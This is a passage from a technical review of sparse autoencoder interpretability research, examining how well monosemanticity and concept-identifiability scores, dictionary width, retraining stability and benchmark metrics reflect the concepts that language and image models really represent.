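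$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

A latent's score is the average of this ratio over pairs of images that activate it. If two images each have 20 active latents and share 10, the ratio is 10/30, or about 0.33. The psychologist Amos Tversky's general formula can give different weights to the features unique to each object, but the researchers weight them equally, which gives the ratio above.

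The new score mostly agrees with the MonoSemanticity score when DINOv3 is the judge, with a correlation above 0.75 for 16 of 18 SAEs. When CLIP is the judge, the correlation ranges from 0.22 to 0.90.

The score is based on the idea that a latent for a single concept tends to fire in similar contexts. A latent for bird wings, for example, would usually be active along with latents for beaks and feathers. The score therefore measures context as much as meaning. A latent that fires only on red things, such as roses, fire engines and stop signs, would be perfectly monosemantic, but it would score very low if those images had no other active latent in common. The score also depends on the other latents in the dictionary. If a dictionary replaced one latent for feathers with a separate one for each species, images of wings would share fewer active latents, and the wing latent's score would fall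 even though its own activations had not changed.

TopK SAEs with 10 active latents scored much higher than those with 32 or 64. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because two images that share only the latent under test have a ratio of 1/19 if each has 10 active latents, but 1/127 if each has 64.

The researchers also tested whether the scores predict how concentrated a concept is in a single latent. They trained a linear classifier to recognise 100 kinds of object from the latents, then switched off the most important latent for each class. A large drop in accuracy means the class depended heavily on one latent, a property closer to concept identifiability than to monosemanticity. Across the 18 SAEs for each image model, the correlation between an SAE's average Tversky score and this drop was 0.84 for DINOv3, 0.78 for CLIP and 0.72 for BLIP2. The MonoSemanticity score correlated with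 the drop about as strongly. However, SAEs with fewer active latents tended to have both higher scores and larger drops, so sparsity might account for much of the correlation.

### Why narrow latents score well

Any score based only on the inputs that activate a latent can be improved by firing on fewer of them. Take a set of 100 dogs that includes 20 poodles, and three hypothetical latents that never fire on anything but dogs:

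| Latent fires on | Similarity of its inputs | Sensitivity | Recall for "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 dogs | Moderate | 1 | 1 |
| All 20 poodles | High | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10 of the poodles, with no visible pattern | High | 0.5 | 0.1 |

An automated explanation could be accurate for the first two latents and would probably look accurate for the third. The MonoSemanticity score would be higher for either poodle latent than for the latent for all dogs, because poodles look more alike than dogs in general. Measuring sensitivity reveals the third latent's gaps but doesn't show that the second is too narrow. Someone has to decide that "dog" is a concept of interest and label the dogs to see that the second latent misses most of them.

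The MonoSemanticity score and sensitivity can favor opposite sparsity levels when training an SAE. Choosing by the MonoSemanticity score would allow very few active latents, while choosing by sensitivity would allow more, because sensitivity in the Gemma Scope SAEs increased with L0. The first result comes from images and the second from text, so the comparison is loose. But the same conflict appeared on SynthSAEBench, where the true concepts are known. A higher L0 improved recall there but reduced precision.

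## What happens when the dictionary grows or is retrained

If each concept has one right latent, dictionaries of different widths should agree on it, and so should two training runs at the same width. Early evidence on width was mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a case where a larger dictionary divided an existing latent with one where it added new information. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues saw a base64 latent split into three. In a 2024 finding, a larger SAE had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one did not represent.

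Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing necessary is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They devised one test for completeness and another for atomicity.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Because latents add up in the reconstruction, researchers can add a latent from one dictionary to another. Leask and colleagues call this stitching. They applied it to eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. They call a latent from a larger SAE novel if adding it to a smaller one lowers the reconstruction error, since it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent overlaps with ones already in the smaller SAE, and the sum counts the shared information twice. In that case, they replace the overlapping latents with the larger SAE's latent. These swaps nearly always lowered L0.

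Because testing every combination would take too long, a latent counted as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. By this test, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE were novel compared with the SAE of width 768. One of them fires on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error was 3.29 on inputs that activate this latent and 2.70 on other inputs. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%.

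The shortcut is rough, because even between SAEs of the same width, 6% of latents have no counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.7. About 90 of the 657 might therefore have appeared without any increase in width. A latent that combined three perpendicular directions equally would also count as novel, because its cosine similarity with each is 0.58. The drop in error is better evidence, since adding such a combination to a dictionary that already had the three parts would usually increase the error. Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, and much of the added width goes to new information rather than to finer divisions.

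### Taking latents apart

Some latents in the larger SAEs each closely matched several latents in a smaller one, so the smaller SAE's latents seemed to have merged. Splitting would not explain this, because it turns one latent into several.

Leask and colleagues use three colours and three shapes to illustrate how a larger dictionary can combine concepts that a smaller one separates. A small dictionary can have six latents, one per colour and one per shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even if colour and shape are independent and the combinations add no information. "Blue" is then split across three latents, each with a recall of one third if the shapes are equally common.

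To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide dictionary instead of on activations. It had 2,304 latents, with four active on average for each direction. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only explanations of a latent's parts, a language model picked the correct latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width.

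This is good evidence that latents in wide dictionaries share components, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of those components. The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and the rest may include whatever is specific to Einstein. Absorption could account for some of the shared components. The "starts with E" part of the Einstein latent is what one would expect if that latent fired in place of a general latent for the letter E, as the "short" latent did for S.

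Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a dictionary that is both complete and atomic, because narrow dictionaries miss features and wide ones contain combinations of features. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several widths for each task. In their probing tests, the effect of width on how well a single latent detected a concept varied by data set.

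### Discovery or fragment?

Suppose a wider dictionary gains a latent for poodles. This latent is a discovery if the list of concepts includes "poodle", but if the list has only "dog", the latent is a fragment of that concept and misses most dogs.

Splitting a latent into several could count as discovery, because researchers use SAEs partly to find distinctions they did not think to list. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different way of training dictionaries. On the image model CLIP, its dictionary of 3,072 latents had one latent for golden retrievers, while its dictionary of 12,288 had six related ones, which responded to features such as fur, tails, muzzle shapes and puppies. Any two of the six shared between 32% and 50% of their images, so they seem to describe different aspects of the dogs rather than sort the dogs into separate groups. Ordinary ReLU and TopK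 SAEs kept nearly the same retriever latent at both widths, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. How much a latent splits therefore depends on the training method as well as on width. L0 also rose from about 32 to 128 between the two *Beyond SAEs* dictionaries, so width may not be the only cause of the split.

One argument for calling a poodle latent a fragment is that it might exist only because it reduces the number of active latents by one. Dorrell's analysis showed that the training loss rewards finer division without limit, whether or not the network uses the distinctions. The latent is also of little use to someone who needs to find every dog, and because wide dictionaries have lower sensitivity, it may not even find every poodle.

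One way to choose between these readings is to check whether the best single latent becomes a worse detector of the broad concept. Choi and colleagues tested this on image classes with 12,288 latents, measuring the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For CLIP, single latents from their finer-grained dictionary averaged 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a ReLU SAE. For DINOv2, the scores were 0.44 and 0.45. The finer latents therefore lost little or no detection performance, at least on those classes.

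The latents' effects on the network's output would be more direct evidence. If switching on the poodle latent changes the output in ways that other dog latents do not, the network uses the distinction. If all the dog latents have the same effect, they look more like pieces of one concept. Zhang and Wang's experiment on "the" and possessives measured such effects, but only for one pair of latents and one output token.

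Human categories could also serve as a standard, but SAEs do not match them especially well. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared words by the sets of latents they activate, mainly in the small language model Gemma 3 270M. Grouping words this way recovered categories such as "bird" no better than grouping them by the model's original activations, and it revealed almost nothing about which members people consider typical.

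Bolik and colleagues then added adjectives to nouns. In the language model, some of the noun's latents stopped firing, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. Ideally, the adjective would add latents without removing any, and wide enough SAEs came close to this in synthetic data. Either latents for combinations or a network that represents "shovel" differently after "yellow" would produce the language model result, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

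The two readings conflict less than they seem to. The defect in an absorbing dictionary is that the dog latent stops firing on poodles. If the dog latent still fires on them, a separate poodle latent does no harm. The dictionary is then useful to people who care about either concept, though it needs an extra active latent for each poodle. Nested dictionaries, such as Matryoshka SAEs, are an attempt to keep both the general and the specific latents.

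### Training the same dictionary twice

Training an SAE again at the same width shows how much of a dictionary depends on chance. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely measure this. They compare two training runs using the MCC from SynthSAEBench (the average cosine after one-to-one matching). They cite earlier work that found standard SAEs shared as few as 30% of their latents between runs, but their own TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M scored an MCC of 0.80. This is close to a best case, because they chose the settings that gave the highest agreement.

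Agreement also varied widely, from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common. Matched latents with similar directions had similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of the two latents' explanations at 8.3 out of 10 when the cosine between their directions was above about 0.58, and at 1.7 for the pairs with the least similar directions.

Excess width reduces agreement between training runs even when a dictionary contains the right concepts. In one synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 concepts. Its best-matching latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true directions, but agreement between runs was only 0.77. Several latents could fit the same concept, and different runs used the extra latents differently.

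Some researchers regard SAE latents as a useful decomposition without assuming it is the only correct one. Song and colleagues argue that even a pragmatic decomposition is more useful if it is stable, and that their results show high stability is achievable, though they accept that perfect agreement on real data is difficult. They answer the claim that SAEs are hopelessly unstable, but not the argument about canonical units, because a stable method could still divide "dog" differently at each dictionary width.

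### Stable directions, unstable activations

Two SAEs can also have identical decoder directions but use them differently. Suppose both have latents for "blue", "square" and "blue square", where the third direction is the sum of the other two, scaled to length 1. One SAE may activate the first two latents on a blue square while the other activates only the third, and both reconstruct the input perfectly.

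*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* therefore defines statistical identifiability in terms of both activations and directions. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the encoders of two independently trained SAEs, and $D$ and $D'$ their decoder matrices. With unlimited data, the SAEs are nearly identifiable if some reordering of the latents, with sign changes allowed, makes both differences small:

$$\|f(x) - \Pi f'(x)\|_2 \le \epsilon_z, \qquad \|D - D'\Pi^\top\| \le \epsilon_D$$

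where the matrix $\Pi$ does the reordering. The paper proves that this holds under three main conditions. Reconstruction error must be low. Latents must occur in varied combinations and at varied strengths, so that no two always fire together. The third condition concerns the set $S$ of latents that are active on at least one of two random inputs. Any combination $z$ of these latents must satisfy

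$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|D_S z\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

where $D_S$ contains their decoder directions and $\delta$ is small. This prevents different combinations from nearly cancelling out. The blue-square dictionary fails if both ways of representing a blue square occur, because adding the first two directions and subtracting $\sqrt{2}$ times the third gives zero.

Three changes to a TopK SAE are meant to meet these conditions. The first allows negative activations, the second penalises violations of the inequality, and the third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its output over several steps. The table shows agreement between runs as each change is added to the previous ones. "Directions" is the average cosine between matched latents, and "active" is the overlap between the sets of latents active on the same input.

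| Design | Synthetic: directions | Synthetic: active | Pythia-160M: directions | Pythia-160M: active | DINOv2: directions | DINOv2: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| With negative activations | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| With penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.59 |
| With multistep encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.36 |

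The gains on synthetic data are very large, but the test favours the new designs. The synthetic concepts have negative strengths about half the time, and an ordinary TopK SAE needs two latents to represent a concept that can be positive or negative, but it has only as many latents as there are concepts. On real activations, the gains are smaller, and the full design is less stable than plain TopK, although it has the lowest reconstruction error. For Pythia-160M, all four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on sparse probing, so greater stability did not make labelled concepts easier to detect.

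Choi and colleagues go further and remove the encoder. For each input, their method searches for the sparse set of activations that best fits the current dictionary, then updates the dictionary. It also corrects the L1 penalty's tendency to make activations too small, and penalises latents that fire together and point in similar directions.

Across two image models and two language models, matched directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 between runs, and matched activations had an average correlation of 0.78. These figures are 18% and 36% higher than the average of six SAE designs, but only 2% and 13% higher than the best design on each measure. The method is slower to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on relatively small models.

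One control experiment shows why agreement between runs is not enough for concept identifiability. Removing the penalty on similar latents raised agreement on directions for CLIP from 0.78 to 0.85, but it also raised the number of duplicate latents from one to 5,564 out of 12,288.

### When are two latents the same?

Most of these comparisons match latents by decoder direction. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov et al., 2026) compares this with checking whether the latents fire together and with checking whether switching them off changes the network's output in the same way. It proves that two latents can share a direction but never fire together, or always fire together but have perpendicular directions, even if both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. When the output is a linear function of the activation, the similarity of two latents' effects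 can't exceed the similarity of their firing.

One method for comparing two dictionaries allows partial matches, so a latent's weight can be split among several counterparts. Each latent's weight is its share of its dictionary's total squared activation. Optimal transport, an optimisation procedure, then moves all the weight from one dictionary to the other, as far as possible between latents that fire together.

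This works well for the earlier absorption example, in which a quarter of the dogs are poodles. When the dictionary changes from the faithful pair to the absorbing pair, 75% of the dog latent's weight goes to the new dog latent and 25% goes to the poodle latent. That 25% is the share of dogs that the new dog latent misses.

Suvorikova and colleagues compared two small SAEs trained on a language model for children's stories. Each SAE had a latent that fired on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the first latent sent 98.75% of its weight to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the second latent's weight. The first therefore behaves more like a part of the second than a copy of it. A one-to-one match would not show this difference. Suvorikova and colleagues caution that such figures do not establish that two latents have the same meaning or effects.

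In SAEs for three larger language models, the latents with the lowest activation together held about 10% of the weight but accounted for 28% to 40% of the disagreement between runs. This fits Song and colleagues' finding that rare latents are the least stable.

### Concepts that form curves or surfaces

Some concepts may have no single right direction to recover. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined the language model Llama 3.1 8B's activations for different values of a concept. The activations for days of the week formed a loop, and those for colours formed a curved surface. When the researchers moved an activation gradually from "Wednesday" towards "Thursday", the model's output probabilities changed smoothly, which suggests that the model uses these shapes.

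A latent can only add more or less of one fixed vector, so reproducing a curve takes several latents. Bhalla and colleagues describe three ways they can share the work:

| Arrangement | Latents that fire as the value changes |
|---|---|
| Capture | The same small group, at varying strengths |
| Shattering | Nearly separate latents for each region of the curve |
| Dilution | Large, overlapping groups, with no small group that covers the curve |

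Monosemanticity and concept identifiability can favour different arrangements of latents. Capture represents "day of the week" with a few latents, each of which responds to many days. Shattering can produce a latent that responds only to "Tuesday", but it splits "day of the week" across many latents.

A circle also doesn't divide naturally into any particular number of pieces. Suppose $n$ latents have directions spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and only one may fire at a time. A point on the circle halfway between two neighbouring directions has a squared error of $\sin^2(\pi/n)$. This is 0.50 with four latents, 0.19 with seven and 0.07 with twelve, so adding latents always reduces this error. If all points on the circle are equally common, rotating all the directions by the same angle gives an equally good dictionary. A continuous property such as hue may have no obvious anchor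 points like the seven days of the week.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this freedom explains some of the disagreement between training runs, because different sets of latents can cover the same curve equally well. The guarantee in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* would not rule this out. Its inequality fails if two inputs together activate three latents whose directions lie in the plane of a circle, because three directions in one plane are always linearly dependent.

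Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution, where reconstructing a curve well took many more latents than the number of dimensions the curve occupied. When the curve represented calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade. In synthetic data, the arrangement depended on how many latents could be active at once. Small groups of latents captured the curves best when the limit was about four, while lower limits led to shattering and higher ones to dilution.

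*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that each SAE design has its own built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged. ReLU and JumpReLU latents fire on one side of a flat boundary, so they suit concepts that such a boundary can separate. TopK latents compete to be active, which lets them separate concepts by angle, but because the number of active latents is fixed, they suit concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions. Changing the design can therefore reveal some concepts and hide others, and retraining with the same design would not show what it misses.

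Curved concepts plausibly cause some of the instability, but these experiments do not test how much. If they are a major cause, latents that cover known curves should agree less between runs than equally common latents for simpler concepts. Choi and colleagues increased agreement by improving how activations are computed, while still assuming that concepts are directions, so part of the instability has another cause.

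Bhalla and colleagues propose interpreting groups of latents instead of single ones. They look for latents that fire together more or less often than their individual frequencies and links to other latents would explain. This method recovered known groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed one for measurement uncertainty in scientific writing. Comparing decoder directions did not recover the known groups. The method is still unreliable, because latents that take part in several concepts blur the boundaries between groups. For a curved concept, a realistic version of concept identifiability would therefore require a small group of latents that researchers can find, rather than a single latent.

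## Do the measures track what they claim to?

Much of the evidence about SAEs for language models consists of scores that can be computed without a full list of the model's concepts. The SAEBench benchmark collects several of these scores, and researchers often use them to choose between SAE designs.

| Score | Procedure | What a high score should mean |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | One language model describes a latent, and another predicts from the description where it fires | Latents are monosemantic |
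| Sparse probing | A *k*-sparse probe detects a labelled concept, such as a profession | Few latents capture the concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Switch off the *N* latents that matter most to a probe for one class, then subtract the damage to probes for other classes from the damage to this one | Few latents capture the class, and they carry little else |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Train a probe on biased data (all doctors are male, say), switch off the *N* latents most associated with gender, and measure how much bias disappears | Few latents capture the unwanted concept |
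| Causal editing (RAVEL) | Copy selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris", then check that the model changes the country but not the language | Different latents carry different attributes |

### Noise

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two SAEs tested once each must differ by about $3.9s$ before the difference is reliable at the 95% level.

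| Score | Average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 data sets, $k=5$ | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 5 data sets, $k=5$ | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 5 data sets, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For TPP at its standard setting of ten latents, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself.

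Training adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each and compared the differences between variants with those between training runs and checkpoints. Of 34 scores, only seven showed differences between variants that chance could not easily explain. Four of these measured reconstruction or the share of latents in use, and the other three were causal editing and the larger sparse probing test at $k=1$ and $k=5$. The variants differed only in how many nested sizes each training step used, so some scores may have shown no difference because the variants were nearly equal on what they measured. Even so, a small gap between two similar designs, each trained once, is poor evidence that one is better on either criterion. Chanin did not test the absorption rate, which is a diagnostic for one specific failure.

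### Agreement with planted concepts

A score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, Chanin applied versions of three scores to 35 SAEs trained on SynthSAEBench, where the true concepts are known. The table shows how closely each score's ranking of the SAEs matched their rankings on two measures of true quality: MCC, which compares decoder directions with concept directions, and F1, which compares when latents fire with when concepts are present.

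| Score | Rank correlation with MCC | Rank correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, $k=1$ | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, $k=16$ | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, $N=500$ | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, $N=500$ | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Sparse probing did best overall. Its correlation with MCC at $k=16$ rose to +0.87 when the target was a combination of planted concepts, such as "either of these two is present". It tracked F1 less well because a probe can set its own threshold for each latent and ignore weak false firings. A high sparse probing score is therefore reasonable evidence that a small number of latents capture a concept, but not that those latents are precise. The score also barely distinguishes SAEs on single planted concepts. At $k=16$, nearly every SAE detected them with accuracy above 0.99, although their MCC ranged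 from 0.56 to 0.79.

SCR failed a simpler test. Chanin built a dictionary with the correct directions and exact activations for the 4,096 most frequent concepts. At $N=10$, this perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

In another comparison on Gemma-2-2b, TPP fell during training for all four SAEs when $N$ was 50 or more, and SCR fell for two of them even at $N=10$. Chanin treats such declines as a fault in the score, but they could also mean that training made the dictionary worse. In *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with too low an L0 moved away from the correct dictionary it started from. The results on planted concepts better support his advice to stop using SCR and TPP.

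This method cannot test automated interpretation, which needs real text, or causal editing, which needs a real language model. Automated interpretation, the most common score for monosemanticity, therefore has no comparable check. Zhang and Wang found that the most dominant latents are less monosemantic, but this finding does not depend on such a check because they repeated it on synthetic data without using explanations.

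### Scores that ignore the decoder

Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a trained Gemma Scope SAE, so that each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction to the reconstruction. He also tested an SAE with random weights and the same L0.

| Score | Trained SAE | Decoder shuffled | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, standard version, $k=5$ | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
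| Sparse probing, larger version, $k=5$ | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| TPP, $N=10$ | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| SCR, $N=10$ | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |

Shuffling left sparse probing and automated interpretation unchanged because both use only the latents' activations. Sensitivity and the scores that compare the images activating a latent also use only activations. These measures can show that a latent fires for one concept, but not that its decoder direction represents only that concept. For example, the "short" latent could get the same interpretation score with or without its hidden "starts with S" component.

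The random SAE is also a better baseline than guessing. An automated interpretation score of 0.79 is about 0.29 above guessing, but only 0.10 above the random SAE's score.

### An audit based on the cost of monosemanticity

Mencattini and colleagues tried to test scores on real SAEs without knowing the concepts. Their rate-distortion-polysemanticity theorem implies that loosening the limits on L0 and reconstruction error can't raise the lowest achievable polysemanticity. They therefore looked at pairs of trained SAEs in which neither L0 nor error was higher for SAE $i$ than for SAE $j$, and at least one was lower. Since SAE $i$ meets tighter limits, they expected it to be at least as polysemantic as SAE $j$.

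Let $\hat{P}$ be a score that is meant to rise with polysemanticity. The violation rate is

$$V = \frac{\text{number of these pairs with } \hat{P}_i < \hat{P}_j}{\text{number of these pairs}}$$

On their account, a faithful score has $V=0$ and a random one has $V=0.5$. They also calculated a rank correlation across the whole collection,

$$\rho = -\operatorname{corr}\left(\operatorname{rank}(R_i) + \operatorname{rank}(D_i),\ \hat{P}_i\right)$$

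where $R_i$ is the L0 of SAE $i$, $D_i$ is its error and corr is Spearman's rank correlation. A faithful score should have a $\rho$ near 1. The table gives results for SAEs trained on Gemma activations.

| Score | $V$, TopK | $\rho$, TopK | $V$, ReLU | $\rho$, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretation | 0.89 | −0.68 | 0.99 | −0.63 |
| SCR | 0.61 | −0.15 | 0.86 | −0.40 |
| TPP | 0.53 | +0.13 | 0.86 | −0.49 |
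| Absorption | 0.48 | +0.18 | 0.77 | −0.23 |
| Splitting | 0.44 | +0.21 | 0.41 | −0.11 |
| Sparse probing | 0.35 | +0.19 | 0.71 | −0.30 |

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that no widely used score clearly tracks polysemanticity and that automated interpretation tracks it worst. The theorem does not support this conclusion, because it concerns the best achievable SAE within each pair of limits, while $V$ compares individual SAEs that were not trained to minimise polysemanticity.

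Even the true measure of polysemanticity could fail this test. In Tang and colleagues' example, training got stuck on an SAE with one latent for two concepts, although an SAE with one latent per concept would have no error. The second SAE has the same L0 as the first, so it meets the tighter limits. The audit counts this as a violation because the second SAE is also less polysemantic.

Comparing only the best SAE within each pair of limits would not fix the test. The theorem's proof works for any score, so a meaningless score would pass as easily as a faithful one.

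The 0.89 means that in 89% of the pairs, the SAE with the better combination of L0 and error also had the better interpretation score. This may be because some SAEs are better trained. Width could also contribute, because a wider dictionary can reduce the error at the same L0, and its narrower latents may be easier to describe.

The two audits also set conflicting standards. Chanin expects a good score to improve as training reduces the error. Mencattini and colleagues would count that improvement as a violation whenever L0 stayed the same or fell. Automated interpretation improves during training, so it passes Chanin's test but does badly on the other.

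The audit therefore weakens the evidence about monosemanticity only slightly. It has even less bearing on concept identifiability, because the theorem's definition of polysemanticity ignores splitting and duplicate latents. The results for sparse probing, splitting and absorption are no reason to distrust those scores when they are used for their intended purposes.

### Dictionaries with random parts

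Korznikov and colleagues trained ordinary SAEs alongside three versions with restricted weights. In the first, the decoder directions stay at random values. In the second, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the third, the encoder rows stay random and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160 and about 74,000 latents.

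| Version | Variance explained | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | Sparse probing, $k=5$ | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

In a single run, automated interpretation averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the version with its decoder near the random start. Korznikov and colleagues say their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, which overstates the result. Across two language models and three layers, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three runs per version. The baselines still came surprisingly close. On sparse probing with one latent, the random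 decoder kept 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing.

The shuffled-decoder test helps explain this. Sparse probing and automated interpretation depend only on when latents fire, and an SAE with a random decoder still has a trained encoder. A random encoder is a harder test for these scores, and it did worse on both, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7 on interpretation. High interpretation scores are therefore some evidence that the encoder has learned something, but not that the decoder directions match the model's concepts.

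The second version is also less random than it sounds, because its directions can gain a substantial learned component. A direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can move until its cosine with the concept is 0.6 and still keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, because $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$. This is possible even though Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has almost no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of a given concept. When they raised the minimum cosine with the starting point to 0.95, which limits the learned component to about 0.31, causal editing fell only from 0.728 to 0.681 and sparse probing from 0.659 to 0.637. So these scores do not depend much on a large learned component either.

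Causal editing uses the decoder, but it also trains a mask that selects which latents to copy. If the mask selects many, the edit can work even when no single latent represents the attribute. On layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and on Llama 3 8B, nearly every version, including the fully trained SAEs, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changed nothing would score 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the target with success at leaving everything else alone. Those comparisons are therefore weak evidence of what training adds.

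For both criteria, these baselines weaken claims that SAEs succeed more than claims that they fail. A high score is weaker evidence of success when a partly random SAE scores nearly as high, but this does not explain the missing "short" or the wide gap between single latents and supervised probes. The baselines also do less to weaken results that already correct for chance, such as those of Klotz and colleagues, who subtracted the scores of untrained SAEs.

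### Latents that match no concept

Sparsity alone can also produce a good monosemanticity score. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied AlphaEarth, a model that describes every 10-metre square of land with 64 numbers derived from satellite data. Their SAEs had 1,024 latents, with about 16 active per square. The researchers compared the latents with published maps of land cover, soil and terrain, sorted into 20 concept groups such as "water" and "cropland".

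A latent counted as aligned with a class if its activation separated squares of that class from other squares, as measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen square of the class activates the latent more than a randomly chosen other square, with ties counting half. The threshold was 0.65, or 0.35 for latents less active on the class. A latent aligned with fewer groups counted as more monosemantic.

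| SAE | Latents aligned with at most one group | Variance left unexplained | Classes with an aligned latent, out of 159 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained Matryoshka | 88% | 3.0% | 146 |
| Trained BatchTopK | 94% | 2.7% | 140 |
| BatchTopK with a random decoder | 89% | 22% | 129 |

The last column uses a looser AUROC threshold of 0.60. The random decoder did as well as the trained Matryoshka SAE on the measure in the first column, and nearly as well as the trained BatchTopK SAE. The original 64 dimensions looked far more polysemantic, with a median of 12 aligned groups per dimension.

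Most of the Matryoshka latents passed because they were aligned with no group (80%), and only 8% were aligned with exactly one. If a latent fires on a share $a$ of a class and never on other squares, its AUROC is $0.5 + a/2$, so it must fire on at least 30% of the class to reach 0.65. But the average latent fires on only 1.6% of all squares. A latent that fired on a tenth of the water and a tenth of the cropland would be polysemantic, but it would be scored as monosemantic because its recall is too low for it to count as aligned with either.

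Benson and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity explains this result and that their count does not show what the dictionary has learned. Other results favour training. Besides the much better reconstruction, the trained BatchTopK SAE covered 11 more classes than the version with the random decoder, though each figure comes from one run. The trained SAEs also did slightly better on the MonoSemanticity score, which compares the images that activate a latent. The latents' specificity came with weaker detection. The most specific aligned latents, one for each concept group, averaged an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.84 for original dimensions selected the same way.

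### One word, two meanings

A unit can also look polysemantic when it responds consistently to one word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, give the example of a neuron that fires for both a financial bank and a river bank. The neuron may mix two unrelated concepts, or it may represent the word "bank".

To separate these effects, they compared the neurons active on the same word with the same meaning, the same word with different meanings, different words with the same meaning, and different words with different meanings. They used 407 words with human-labelled meanings and nine language models with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. In every model, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. They summarise the difference as

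$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{O_{\text{same word, different meaning}} - O_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{O_{\text{same word, same meaning}} - O_{\text{different word, different meaning}}}$$

where $O$ is the average overlap. For the largest model, $R_{\text{lex}}$ was 0.45. If word and meaning contribute separately, as their controls suggest, the word accounts for $(1 + 0.45)/2$ of the range, or nearly three quarters.

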